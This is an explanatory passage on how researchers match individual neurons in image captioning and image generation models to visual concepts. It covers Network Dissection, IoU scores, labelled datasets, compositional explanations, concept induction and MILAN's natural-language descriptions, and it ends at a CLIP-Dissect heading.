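# Individual neurons and visual concepts in captioning and image generation models

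## What counts as a neuron, and how captioning and image generation models are built

A neural network that describes or draws pictures consists of layers, each of which outputs a long list of numbers. Researchers often call one entry in this list a neuron. Many entries follow no pattern a person could name, but some rise and fall with one recognisable thing, such as horses, trees or windows.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) describe neuron 2019 in layer 14 of GPT-J, a language model that they used to write captions. The neuron's activity marks the horses in a photograph, and it makes words such as "horses" and "ponies" more likely in the caption. To find out whether it helps produce the word "horse" or is just active while other parts of the network produce it, we need to know what kind of thing this neuron is and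 where it sits between the picture and the caption.

### What the word "neuron" refers to

In networks built for images, a neuron usually means a channel of a convolutional layer. Such a layer slides a set of small filters over the picture or the previous layer's output. Each filter produces one number at every position, and these numbers form a grid called a feature map. The whole channel counts as one unit, regardless of the grid's size. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines VGG-16, an image classifier with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. Because a feature map keeps the picture's layout, researchers can enlarge it and lay it over the outline of an object.

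GPT-J is a transformer and works differently. It keeps a running vector for every token (a word, a piece of a word or, in a captioner, a patch of the image), and each layer adds its output to that vector. This running vector is the residual stream. Some of the additions come from feed-forward layers, which Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write as a sum over neurons:

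$$y = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i + b$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector, $k_i$ holds the input weights of neuron $i$, $v_i$ holds its output weights, $b$ is a constant, and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The neuron's activation is a single number that depends on how well $x$ matches its input weights. The neuron adds its output weights to the residual stream in proportion to that number. GPT-J has 16,384 such neurons in each of 28 layers, about 459,000 in all.

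*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that when a nonlinear function acts on each number in a layer separately, concepts have a reason to line up with those individual numbers rather than with arbitrary mixtures of them. It uses the word "neuron" only for these directions, which excludes the coordinates of the residual stream. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested whether concepts line up with individual units, using 256 units of the image classifier AlexNet. The experiment rotated the layer's output at random, so that every new unit was a blend of the old ones. The rotation loses no information, and a network that undoes it classifies exactly as before, yet the number of distinct concepts that matched some unit fell by 80%. The match between units and concepts therefore depends on the axes the network learned, at least in that layer.

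Some studies of diffusion models use "neuron" to mean a single entry of a weight matrix rather than a unit; "weight neuron" is a clearer term. The first feed-forward matrix in each GPT-J layer connects 4,096 inputs to 16,384 units, so it has about 67 million weight neurons. Setting a unit to zero removes its whole output, whereas deleting one weight removes only one of the unit's 4,096 inputs. A weight also has the same value for every picture, so it can't be "active on horses" in the way a unit can. It can be linked to a concept only through what it does to its input or what changes when it is removed.

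The other is the SAE feature, an entry in the code of a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that rewrites the original model's activations. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use "unit" for any single number computable from the input, including SAE features. This broad definition makes scoring methods easier to compare, but it doesn't distinguish numbers the model computes from those computed by a tool researchers have added.

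### A captioner, a GAN and a diffusion model

Most captioners discussed here have an image encoder, a projection and a language model. *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023) describes multimodal language models in general this way. The horse unit comes from an unusually simple version that Merullo, Castricato and colleagues built in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022). The encoder, BEIT, cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and turns each into a vector of 1,024 numbers. A single linear map converts each vector to 4,096 numbers, the width of GPT-J's residual stream. GPT-J receives the 196 vectors as if they were words, followed by the text "A picture of", and continues the sentence one token at a time.

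Merullo and colleagues trained only the linear map and left BEIT and GPT-J unchanged. BEIT had been trained only on images, and GPT-J only on text. The version with BEIT conveyed visual properties such as an animal's size well, but it was worse than versions whose encoders had learned from labels or captions at conveying the exact category, such as hippo or elephant. The design is also practical for studying neurons because each feed-forward neuron in GPT-J has one activation per image patch, and the 196 activations can be arranged in a 14 by 14 grid that is very similar to a feature map.

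The generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a list of random numbers into an image. It takes no input image and, in the versions discussed here, no text. A second network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, which provides the training signal. The generator in Bau and colleagues' 2020 study passes 512 random numbers through 15 convolutional layers to produce a kitchen scene of 256 by 256 pixels. It is trained without labels for objects such as ovens. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) splits the generator into two parts, which can be done at any layer. The early part computes $r = h(z)$ from the random vector $z$, and the rest produces the image $x = f(r)$. Each channel of $r$ is a unit, and a researcher can overwrite it before $f$ runs.

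Text-to-image diffusion models replace the single pass with many. During training, a network learns to predict the random noise that its trainers have added to an image. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise $x_T$ and removes part of the predicted noise at each step. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, give the full formula, which has this shape:

$$x_{t-1} = a_t\,\bigl(x_t - b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y)\bigr)$$

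The network predicts the noise $\epsilon_\theta$ from the current image, the step number $t$ and the prompt $y$. The number $b_t$ sets how much of the predicted noise to subtract, and $a_t$ rescales what is left. Both are fixed in advance for each step. The network receives the prompt as embeddings, which are vectors that a text encoder computes beforehand.

In most of these models the prompt reaches the image only through cross-attention. Three learned matrices produce queries $Q$ from the image and keys $K$ and values $V$ from the prompt, and the layer returns

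$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. Each position in the image compares its query with the key of every prompt token, and then takes in a weighted average of the tokens' values. A position where a horse is forming can in this way draw mostly on the word "horse".

In Stable Diffusion and many similar models, these layers are part of a U-Net, a largely convolutional network that shrinks the image representation in several stages and then expands it again. Many later generators use a transformer instead, and some of those process text and image tokens in the same attention layers, with no separate cross-attention.

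Hintersdorf and colleagues call one output of a value layer a neuron. It is a unit, since it is one number in a layer's output, but it would not count as a neuron under Elhage and colleagues' stricter usage, because no nonlinear function acts on it alone. The layer's values depend only on the prompt, so the unit has one activation per prompt token, the same at every denoising step, and no map over the image like a convolutional channel has.

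### Active there, active only there, and causing it

Calling a unit "the horse neuron" implies that it is active where horses appear (location), that it is active only there (selectivity), and that it causes horses, or the word for them, to appear in the output (causal effect). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require all three in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks. Their example is the concept "blue". The neuron's activation should be high at the word and near zero elsewhere, and changing it should shift the output towards or away from blue things.

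A unit can respond to every picture of a concept without being selective for that concept. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a unit that fires for pets and six pictures, which show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "dog" would look perfect on a test that showed only dogs, because every dog picture activates the unit, but a third of the pictures that activate it contain no dog. The label "animal" has the opposite problem, because everything that activates the unit is an animal but only half the animals activate it. Intersection over union, which divides the number of pictures covered by both the unit and the label by the number covered by either, gives 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 1 for "pet".

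Real units also miss some instances of their concept. Unit 314 in the kitchen generator is associated with windows, and thresholding its peak activity correctly distinguishes generated images with a large window from other images 78.2% of the time. Bau and colleagues show generated kitchens with windows in which the unit stays off.

Nor does selectivity establish a causal effect. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored units in image classifiers with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

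$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's mean activity for its favourite class and $\mu_{-max}$ its mean activity for all the others. A unit that treats all classes alike scores 0, and a unit that fires for one class only scores 1. They then forced units to zero, which is called ablation, and measured the damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In networks for small photographs it was −0.428, so there the more selective units tended to matter less.

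That result is about damage to the network as a whole, and an average can hide a large loss on one class. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units of VGG-16 that mattered most for recognising ski resorts, accuracy on ski resorts fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The top four of those units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. This doesn't refute Morcos and colleagues, because the researchers picked the 20 units by their effect and not by their selectivity, but it does mean that a causal test has to measure the effect on the concept in question.

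Ablation can miss what a unit does if other units do the same job, because removing one may then change nothing. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn in *Selectivity considered harmful* that this redundancy can make single-unit results misleading. Removing many units at once avoids the problem but doesn't show what each unit does. Schwettmann and colleagues ablated up to 6,400 units together, so their causal result holds for the group, and the effect of unit 2019 alone is still only inferred from its output weights.

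A unit in an image generator fires before the picture exists, so it can't be detecting a lamp shade in the picture, but its activity doesn't prove that it causes the lamp shade either. Later layers might ignore its signal, or draw the lamp from other units that are active at the same time. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues therefore test units by overwriting their values. They say a set of units causes an object if the object disappears when the units are turned off (ablation) and appears when they are forced to a high value (insertion). They also found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit.

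### Units that respond to several things

Unlike a unit that fires for dogs and cats, a polysemantic unit has no sensible label, because the things it responds to have no evident connection. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. In the language model Geva and colleagues studied, people who read the texts that most strongly activated a neuron found 3.6 patterns per neuron on average, though some of those patterns may well be related.

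One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a tiny network that had to store five input features in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the points of a pentagon. Neighbouring points are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. This interference does little harm as long as features seldom occur together. It is harder to show that large networks do the same, and Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far their toy results carry over. Even when a network has enough dimensions, a unit can be polysemantic just because concepts lie at an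 angle to it.

### CLIP, CLIPScore and FID

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text. Training pulls the vectors of a picture and its caption together in a shared space and pushes mismatched pairs apart. Captioning models often use CLIP's image encoder, and diffusion models often use its text encoder.

CLIPScore measures how well a text fits a picture by taking the cosine similarity of their vectors from the same two encoders. It doesn't compare the text with a human-written caption, so a caption that calls a pool a lake can still get credit, as Merullo and colleagues note. Papers scale the score differently (captions score about 24 in Schwettmann and colleagues' paper and around 70 in Merullo and colleagues'), so only scores from the same paper are comparable.

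Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones. It passes both sets through an image classifier called Inception and measures how far apart the means and covariances of the resulting vectors are, so a lower score is better. An ablation that leaves FID unchanged has kept the images realistic as a group, but FID doesn't measure whether any one image still contains a particular object, such as a horse.

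## Benchmark images and labels for matching units to visual concepts

To check whether a unit is active on horses, researchers need pictures in which someone has marked the horses. Bau and colleagues automated this check in *Network Dissection*. They treat the area where each unit is active as an outline of one kind of thing and compare it with outlines that people drew. Later methods mostly keep this idea but change the labels or the score, or look at several units together.

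### How Network Dissection labels a unit

The researchers run a large set of labelled images through a trained network and record each unit's feature map. This takes no further training and no gradients. For each unit $k$ they then find the threshold $T_k$ that its activation $a_k$ exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in all images:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

Each unit has the same threshold for every image, so its activation may exceed the threshold across half of one image and nowhere in the next hundred.

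A feature map is much coarser than a photograph. The researchers therefore enlarge it by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values smoothly, until it is as large as the human-drawn mask. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$ form the unit's mask $M_k(x)$ for image $x$. If $L_c(x)$ is the human mask for concept $c$, the score is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

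where the bars count pixels. Both sums run over the dataset before the division, so large objects weigh more than small ones. The sums skip images that have no labels of the same type as $c$. A photograph without material labels may still show plenty of wood, for example, and including it would wrongly lower the score of a unit that responds to wood.

The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label if the score is above 0.04. Several units can share a label, so Bau and colleagues compare layers by the number of distinct labels.

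A unit with a low IoU can still be a good detector, so a cut-off as low as 0.04 can be reasonable. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has an IoU of only 0.09 with aeroplanes. In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues used a simple threshold on its peak activation to separate photographs of aeroplanes from photographs of other objects, with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. The unit's IoU is low because IoU also depends on how well it traces an aeroplane's shape, which it does badly.

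Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels in *Network Dissection*. Raters saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, 71% of the automatic labels passed, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, which the researchers attributed to a shortage of suitable colour and texture labels. These percentages cover only units that people had been able to describe (194 of 256 in the last convolutional layer).

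### A worked example on a 14 by 14 grid

The feature maps in VGG-16's last convolutional layer and the patch grid in the GPT-J captioner are both 14 by 14, which gives 196 positions. Suppose we take a single photograph and count the unit as active at the top 5% of positions, which is about 10. If a horse covers 20 positions and 8 of the 10 active positions lie on it, the two regions together cover 10 + 20 − 8 = 22 positions, so the IoU is 8/22, or 0.36.

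Now suppose that the unit is a perfect horse detector and all 10 active patches lie on the horse. The overlap is 10 and the union is 20, so the score is still only 0.5. No unit can do better here, because the threshold allows 10 active patches and the horse needs 20. In general, if the unit is active on a share $\tau$ of the area and the concept covers a share $q$, the highest possible score is

$$\frac{\min(\tau, q)}{\max(\tau, q)}$$

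Network Dissection sets its threshold over the whole dataset, so a unit can be active on more patches when the horse is large. The limit then applies to the dataset totals, and it can be tight for colours. Bau and colleagues' dataset assigns one of 11 colour names to every pixel, so each colour covers about 9% of the pixels on average. A unit that is active on 0.5% of the pixels can't score much above 0.055 for a colour with average coverage, even if it is never active on any other colour. For a colour that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, the same unit can't reach 0.04. IoU scores are therefore a poor way to compare a unit for a common concept with a unit for a rarer one.

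### Broden, ADE20K and COCO

Bau and colleagues merged five existing datasets to create Broden (Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset) for *Network Dissection*. It covers 1,197 concepts, and Fong and Vedaldi (2018) report in *Net2Vec* that it has more than 60,000 images.

| Type of label | Concepts | Average images per concept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | ADE20K |
| Object | 584 | 491 | ADE20K, Pascal-Context |
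| Part | 234 | 854 | ADE20K, Pascal-Part |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | OpenSurfaces |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Describable Textures |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Computed from the pixels |

The counts for each type add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to more than one type. One pixel can have several labels. If a black region is labeled "left front cat leg" in the original dataset, Broden gives it the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, so their masks don't show where in the image the concept appears.

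Many of Broden's labels come from ADE20K, a set of about 25,000 pictures of everyday scenes. For *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016) had a single expert outline everything in the pictures, including parts and sometimes parts of parts, such as the rim of a car's wheel. The expert added new names as needed and ended with 2,693 kinds of object and background and 476 kinds of part. An average image shows 10.5 different kinds of object. Six months later the same person relabelled 61 of the images, and 82.4% of the pixels got the same label. The disagreements were split about equally between different boundaries, different names (a "car" became a "truck") and objects the expert missed in one of the two rounds. Two outside annotators labelled 20 images and disagreed with the expert on 58.5% and 75% of the pixels, mostly because they marked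 far fewer objects. A unit therefore cannot match such labels perfectly, whatever it responds to.

COCO covers fewer kinds of things but has many more examples of each. For *Microsoft COCO* (2014), Lin, Maire and colleagues collected 328,000 photographs and paid crowd workers to outline 2.5 million individual objects, such as each horse in a herd. They searched for pairs such as "dog + car" because a search for "dog" alone mostly finds large dogs in the middle of the picture. People also wrote five captions for each photograph. *From Show to Tell* (2021), a survey of image captioning, calls COCO the field's most commonly used dataset.

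COCO's masks have gaps. The first release outlined only 80 of the 91 planned categories. It left out windows, doors and mirrors because they were ambiguous and hard to label, and hats and shoes because there were too many of them. Lin and colleagues also excluded background such as sky, street and grass. In a dense crowd, workers outlined 10 to 15 people and then drew one shape around the rest, so anyone who scores a "person" unit has to decide whether to count that shape. COCO-Stuff, a later extension, adds background labels. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses it to label the units of a scene classifier.

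### Labels for captioners and for generators

A captioner takes photographs as input, so researchers can test its units on any of these datasets. COCO is the most convenient, because they can check on the same photograph whether a unit is active on a horse and whether people mention the horse in their captions. They need ADE20K or Broden instead to test a unit that responds to windows.

The image network inside a captioner can learn object units from captions alone. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, trained an image network from scratch together with a caption-writing network, using only COCO's photographs and captions. They dissected the image network's last convolutional layer with Broden and found many units that matched objects, although the training data did not label object locations. *CoSy* (2024), a study of how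 to evaluate unit descriptions, notes that mask-based methods apply mainly to convolutional units. They can also be applied to transformer units that have one activation per image patch, as in the GPT-J captioner.

Generated pictures come without human labels. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues used a segmentation network trained on ADE20K to label every pixel of these pictures, then compared its masks with the units' activity. The network distinguishes 335 kinds of object and 1,452 parts. The researchers created many of these parts by splitting each object's bounding box into top, bottom, left and right halves.

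The segmentation network makes many mistakes, with a mean IoU of 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A generator unit may therefore score low even though it helps draw the object it is labeled with, because the segmentation network misses that object. A unit could also be wrongly matched to windows if it helps draw other shapes that the network mistakes for windows.

Some units, such as the value-layer outputs in cross-attention, have no spatial map over the image. Researchers can't compute their IoU with an object's outline, so they have to use the words of the prompt as labels.

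### Comparing units with random directions

Finding units that match concepts doesn't prove that individual units are special, because random mixtures of units might match just as many concepts. This would happen if concepts corresponded to almost any direction in the space of a layer's outputs. Earlier researchers had concluded that they do, and Bau and colleagues designed the rotation experiment in *Network Dissection* to test that conclusion.

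The full random rotation removed 80% of the distinct concepts. With partial rotations, the number of concepts fell as the rotation got larger. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The number of concepts fell in both, and it fell further in the scene network, which started with more units that matched concepts.

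To test whether a rotated output is harder for later layers to learn from, Zhou and colleagues froze the lower layers of AlexNet and retrained the upper layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original output and 51.7% with the rotated one, so the upper layers can work without the original axes. Batch normalization, a technique that rescales each unit's activity during training, seemed to reduce the number of matched concepts significantly while accuracy rose slightly. The researchers suspect that it lets the network rotate its axes more freely as it learns.

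The experiment is good evidence that single units align with concepts better than random directions do. But random directions are a weak baseline, because someone looking for horses would choose a direction that fits horses. The experiment doesn't show whether such a direction would align with the concept better than the best single unit does.

### Combinations of units

Fong and Vedaldi made this comparison in *Net2Vec*. For each concept they learned one weight $w_k$ per unit and predicted a mask from all the units in the layer:

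$$M(x; w) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}\bigl(A_k(x) > T_k\bigr)\right)$$

Here $A_k(x)$ is the unit's map, the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 where the map exceeds the unit's threshold and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The mask consists of the pixels where this value exceeds one half. A single unit is the special case in which all weights but one are zero.

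On images not used in training, the combination of units did at least as well as the best single unit for 75.7% of the concepts in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and 91.6% in its first. Fong and Vedaldi then limited the number of units. In the last layer, which has 256 units, outlines stopped improving at about 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. They also found units that served several concepts, such as unit 66, which responds to the torsos of farm animals and was useful for sheep, horses and cows.

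When IoU was measured on individual images, the best single units for "dog" and "train" scored exactly zero on many images that contained a dog or a train, often because the unit's activation did not exceed the threshold at any position. A dataset-wide score hides these cases, and a gallery of a unit's most active images leaves them out.

I would not conclude from this that single units are irrelevant, and neither do Fong and Vedaldi. For 82% of the concepts in the last layer, units with a higher individual IoU also tended to get larger weights. The comparison also favours the combination because it has one adjustable weight per unit, learned from labelled examples. A good result shows that the other units contain information about dogs, but not that the network uses that particular combination. *Net2Vec* also computes IoU only on images that contain the concept, so it doesn't penalise a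 "dog" combination for being active in pictures without dogs.

### Logical combinations of concepts

A unit may also match a combination of concepts better than any single one. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the IoU score but allowed labels that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. One unit in their scene classifier matches "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

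There are too many formulas to try them all, so the method uses beam search. It starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each with every other concept, keeps the ten best results and repeats. The mean IoU over the units rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. For unit 106, the best single label is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula includes pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places, excludes football fields, and has an IoU of 0.17. The unit evidently responds to sports grounds, and "bullring" was the closest single label.

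Some of the gain is automatic, because the search can always return a shorter formula, so raising the length limit shouldn't lower the score. A long list of concepts joined by OR can also describe a unit that has no single meaning. Mu and Andreas therefore read the formulas of 128 units themselves and judged that 69% had learned some meaningful combination and 31% were polysemantic. This split depends on their judgement of which concepts belong together.

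Later work addresses two weaknesses of Mu and Andreas's method. The method uses only the top 0.5% of activations, so *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) scores formulas for separate ranges of activation. Beam search can also miss the best formula, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a method intended to always find it.

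### Concept induction

*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) describes concept induction, which needs only a list of the objects in each image, not their outlines. The researchers collect images that activate a neuron and images that don't, and a reasoning program searches for a logical description that fits the first group and not the second. The program has a hierarchy of concepts, so it can use a general term that covers several listed objects. Because the method uses only whole images, it works for the dense layers near a classifier's output, whose units have no spatial activation map.

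Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, applied it to a dense layer of 64 neurons in a classifier for ten kinds of scene. Images that reach at least 80% of a neuron's maximum activation form the positive set $P$, and images at or below 20% form the negative set $N$. The program scores a description $E$ by its coverage:

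$$\mathrm{coverage}(E) = \frac{|Z_1| + |Z_2|}{|P \cup N|}$$

where $Z_1$ contains the positive images that fit the description and $Z_2$ the negative images that don't. Images between 20% and 80% don't count at all, which makes a high score easier to reach.

They then tested each label on new pictures from Google Images and confirmed it if at least 80% of the pictures for that label activated the neuron. This confirmed labels for 32 of the 64 neurons, including "crosswalk", "skyscraper" and "dishwasher". The same procedure had confirmed labels for 19 neurons on ADE20K.

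The neurons are much less selective than a reader might conclude from these numbers. Pictures for the label "fence" activated the fence neuron 99% of the time, but non-target pictures also activated it 78% of the time. For 18 of the 32 confirmed neurons, the non-target rate was above 50%. The crosswalk neuron was the most selective, activating for 81% of target pictures and 23% of non-target pictures. Still, 29 of the 32 neurons were significantly more active on target pictures in a statistical test, so most labels describe a real preference, though a name like "the fence neuron" overstates it.

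Two studies from late 2026 extend the method. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) labels neurons in networks that recognise musical genres and instruments, with descriptions such as "Soft AND Melodic". *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) uses measured properties of the image patches around the subject and examines three depths of the network. It notes that earlier applications relied on object labels for whole images and examined only the last dense layer.

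### Where the labels go wrong

A method with a fixed vocabulary can't find a concept that the vocabulary lacks. Mu and Andreas found a unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which makes sense because all three have vertical rails, a concept Broden has no label for. A unit like this gets a low score or a misleading name, so a count of labelled units will underestimate how many respond to something recognisable. Free descriptions, such as the human-written ones in the MILANNOTATIONS dataset, avoid this particular problem.

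Objects that appear together cause a different kind of error. If nearly every bathroom picture shows both a toilet and a bidet, we can't tell which one activates the unit from a list of the objects in each picture. Outlines of the objects help because the two occupy different pixels, but only if the unit's activation map is fine enough to separate them. During training, a unit can also switch from matching one object to matching another that appears with it. Zhou and colleagues followed two units that first matched roads and later matched cars and aeroplanes.

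Rare concepts are hard for both people and algorithms. ADE20K has a few very common classes and a long tail that appear only a handful of times, and Broden accepts a concept with as few as ten images. In *Net2Vec*, the learned combination was worse than a single unit at detecting whether an image contained the concept for 133 concepts, 103 of which had at most 20 positive training examples. The fixed threshold also limits IoU for rare concepts. An object that appears in 491 of 60,000 images and fills 5% of each covers about 0.04% of all pixels, so a unit active on 0.5% of pixels could score at most about 0.08. Leaving out images without object labels raises this limit somewhat, but a perfect detector for a rare object may still score close to the cut-off.

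The cut-offs are conventions. Bau and colleagues used the top 0.5% of activations in 2017 and the top 1% in 2020. They report that changing the IoU cut-off alters how many units count as detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable. This supports comparisons between networks, but it doesn't show whether a unit with a score of 0.05 deserves its label. In concept induction, the audio study uses a cut-off of 60% of a neuron's maximum activation, while the image studies report using 80%. One image study's figures don't fit an 80% cut-off at the confirmation stage. For one "snowy mountain" neuron, 53% of the non-target pictures count as activating it, although their median activation is 0.23 and the median for target pictures is 5.99. The cut-off actually used must have been close to zero.

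One way to test a label without relying on the original dataset is to generate new pictures of the concept. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this for an image classifier in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*. Pictures generated from Network Dissection's labels activated the right unit 45% of the time, compared with 86% for labels from their own method. Their method discards labels that fail this kind of test, which partly explains its advantage, but 45% is still a poor result for Network Dissection.

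A label may fit a neuron better than tests on generated pictures suggest. Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, paired photographs with Stable Diffusion pictures of the same kind of scene and the same listed objects. For neurons whose label matched an object in the photograph, the photograph produced the stronger activation in 66% of the pairs when the generator used text alone, and in 74% when it also used the photograph. Blurring or compressing the photographs did not fully reproduce the difference.

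## Describing what a unit responds to in open-ended language

A vocabulary like Broden's contains only concepts that people have marked in photographs, so it always has gaps. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) shows a unit in a scene classifier that is active on patches of grass near animals but not on other grass. Describing this unit takes a phrase, because "grass" is too broad and "animal" names the wrong part of the picture. Joining the two with AND doesn't help, since a pixel that shows grass doesn't show an animal and the two outlines hardly overlap.

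### MILAN

Hernandez and colleagues' method, MILAN, produces such phrases. For each unit it takes the 15 images in a dataset that activate the unit most, and highlights the region of each image where the activation exceeds the unit's 99th percentile. If $E$ is this set of regions, MILAN looks for the description $d$ with the highest pointwise mutual information:

$$\arg\max_d \;\bigl[\log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)\bigr]$$

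Here $p(d \mid E)$ is the probability that a person who sees these regions would describe them as $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would use $d$ for any unit at all. The second term penalises descriptions that would fit almost anything. A captioning network that takes all 15 regions as input at once estimates the first probability, and a small language model estimates the second.

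The full penalty led to clumsy sentences because it also penalized common words such as "the". Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiply the second term by 0.2, which makes the descriptions more fluent but somewhat less specific. They apply the formula only to the 50 candidates that a beam search through the captioning network returns. Suppose people would say "grass" with probability 0.10 for these regions and 0.02 for any unit, and "grass near animals" with probabilities 0.04 and 0.001. Under the full penalty, the longer phrase scores higher, at 3.7 against 1.6. With the weight of 0.2, "grass" scores higher, at −1.5 against −1.8.

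Both networks learned from MILANNOTATIONS, a dataset that Hernandez and colleagues collected for this purpose. It covers about 20,000 units in seven trained networks. Four are versions of the classifiers AlexNet and ResNet-152, each trained once on ImageNet (photographs of 1,000 kinds of object) and once on Places365 (365 kinds of scene). Two are versions of BigGAN, an image generator, with 8,736 units between them. The last is DINO, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. For each unit, three crowd workers looked at 15 highlighted regions and each summed them up in one sentence, which produced about 60,000 descriptions in total.

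The people who wrote the descriptions often disagreed. One ResNet-152 unit was described as "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". Hernandez and colleagues measured agreement with BERTScore, which compares the words of two sentences using a language model's embeddings and gives identical sentences a score of 1. The average for each network was between 0.17 and 0.27, with BigGAN at 0.24 and 0.26. Some of the disagreement is about wording and some is about what the regions have in common, and BERTScore doesn't separate the two.

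On networks left out of its training, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 against the human descriptions, while Network Dissection's labels scored 0.21 to 0.25. Without the penalty for generic descriptions, the captioning network scored 0.27 to 0.34, and the penalty improved the score on all four networks tested. MILAN's scores are higher than the agreement between people, but this doesn't mean it describes units better than a person does. Its descriptions average 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for people's, and short, plain wording may resemble several people's answers moderately well. Newer captioning networks trained on the same data scored only slightly higher. In *DeViL* (2023), the best alternative averaged 0.382, compared with 0.362 for MILAN.

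MILAN's mistaken descriptions tend to be vague or to name something familiar. It described a unit for brass instruments as "noodle dishes", and a BigGAN unit that a person had called "sea life" as "similar color patterns". When Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, applied MILAN to 512 units of a CLIP image encoder, it labelled 168 of them "text". Their method, which shows a grid of similar top images to the multimodal model GPT-4V, gave many of these units narrower descriptions, such as a specific word, or text from video games.

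A vague description can still be useful. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of ten kinds of object. Half of the photographs had the object's name written in a corner. The classifier got 58.8% right on test photographs with random names written on them, compared with 69.9% on photographs without misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of 1,024 units, and deleting 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 points. The same deletion procedure gained less than one point without the descriptions. The researchers used the misleading photographs to decide when to stop deleting, but the gain was still 3.1 points when they didn't.

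### What the top images hide

Fifteen images are 0.03% of a dataset of 50,000 photographs. A hypothetical unit's activation is the sum of 6 if a photograph contains grass and 3 if it contains a dog. We count the unit as active when its activation is above 5.

| Photographs | Number | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 40 | 9 |
| Grass without a dog | 200 | 6 |
| Dog without grass | 60 | 3 |
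| Neither | 700 | 0 |

The unit activates for exactly those photographs in the set that contain grass. Most people who saw only its top ten images would call it a dog unit, because all ten show a dog on grass and the dog stands out. Of the 240 photographs that activate the unit, only 40 contain a dog, and the 60 photographs of dogs on sofas and pavements don't activate it. Over the whole set, the IoU is 40/300, or 0.13, for "dog" and 1 for "grass".

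Highlighting the active region makes this error less likely, since a highlighted lawn suggests that the unit responds to grass. This requires a fine enough activation map and a describer that describes only what is highlighted. For one DINO unit, a person described the highlighted regions as "the crowd", but MILAN described them as "athletes", who were presumably next to the crowd.

### CLIP-Dissect

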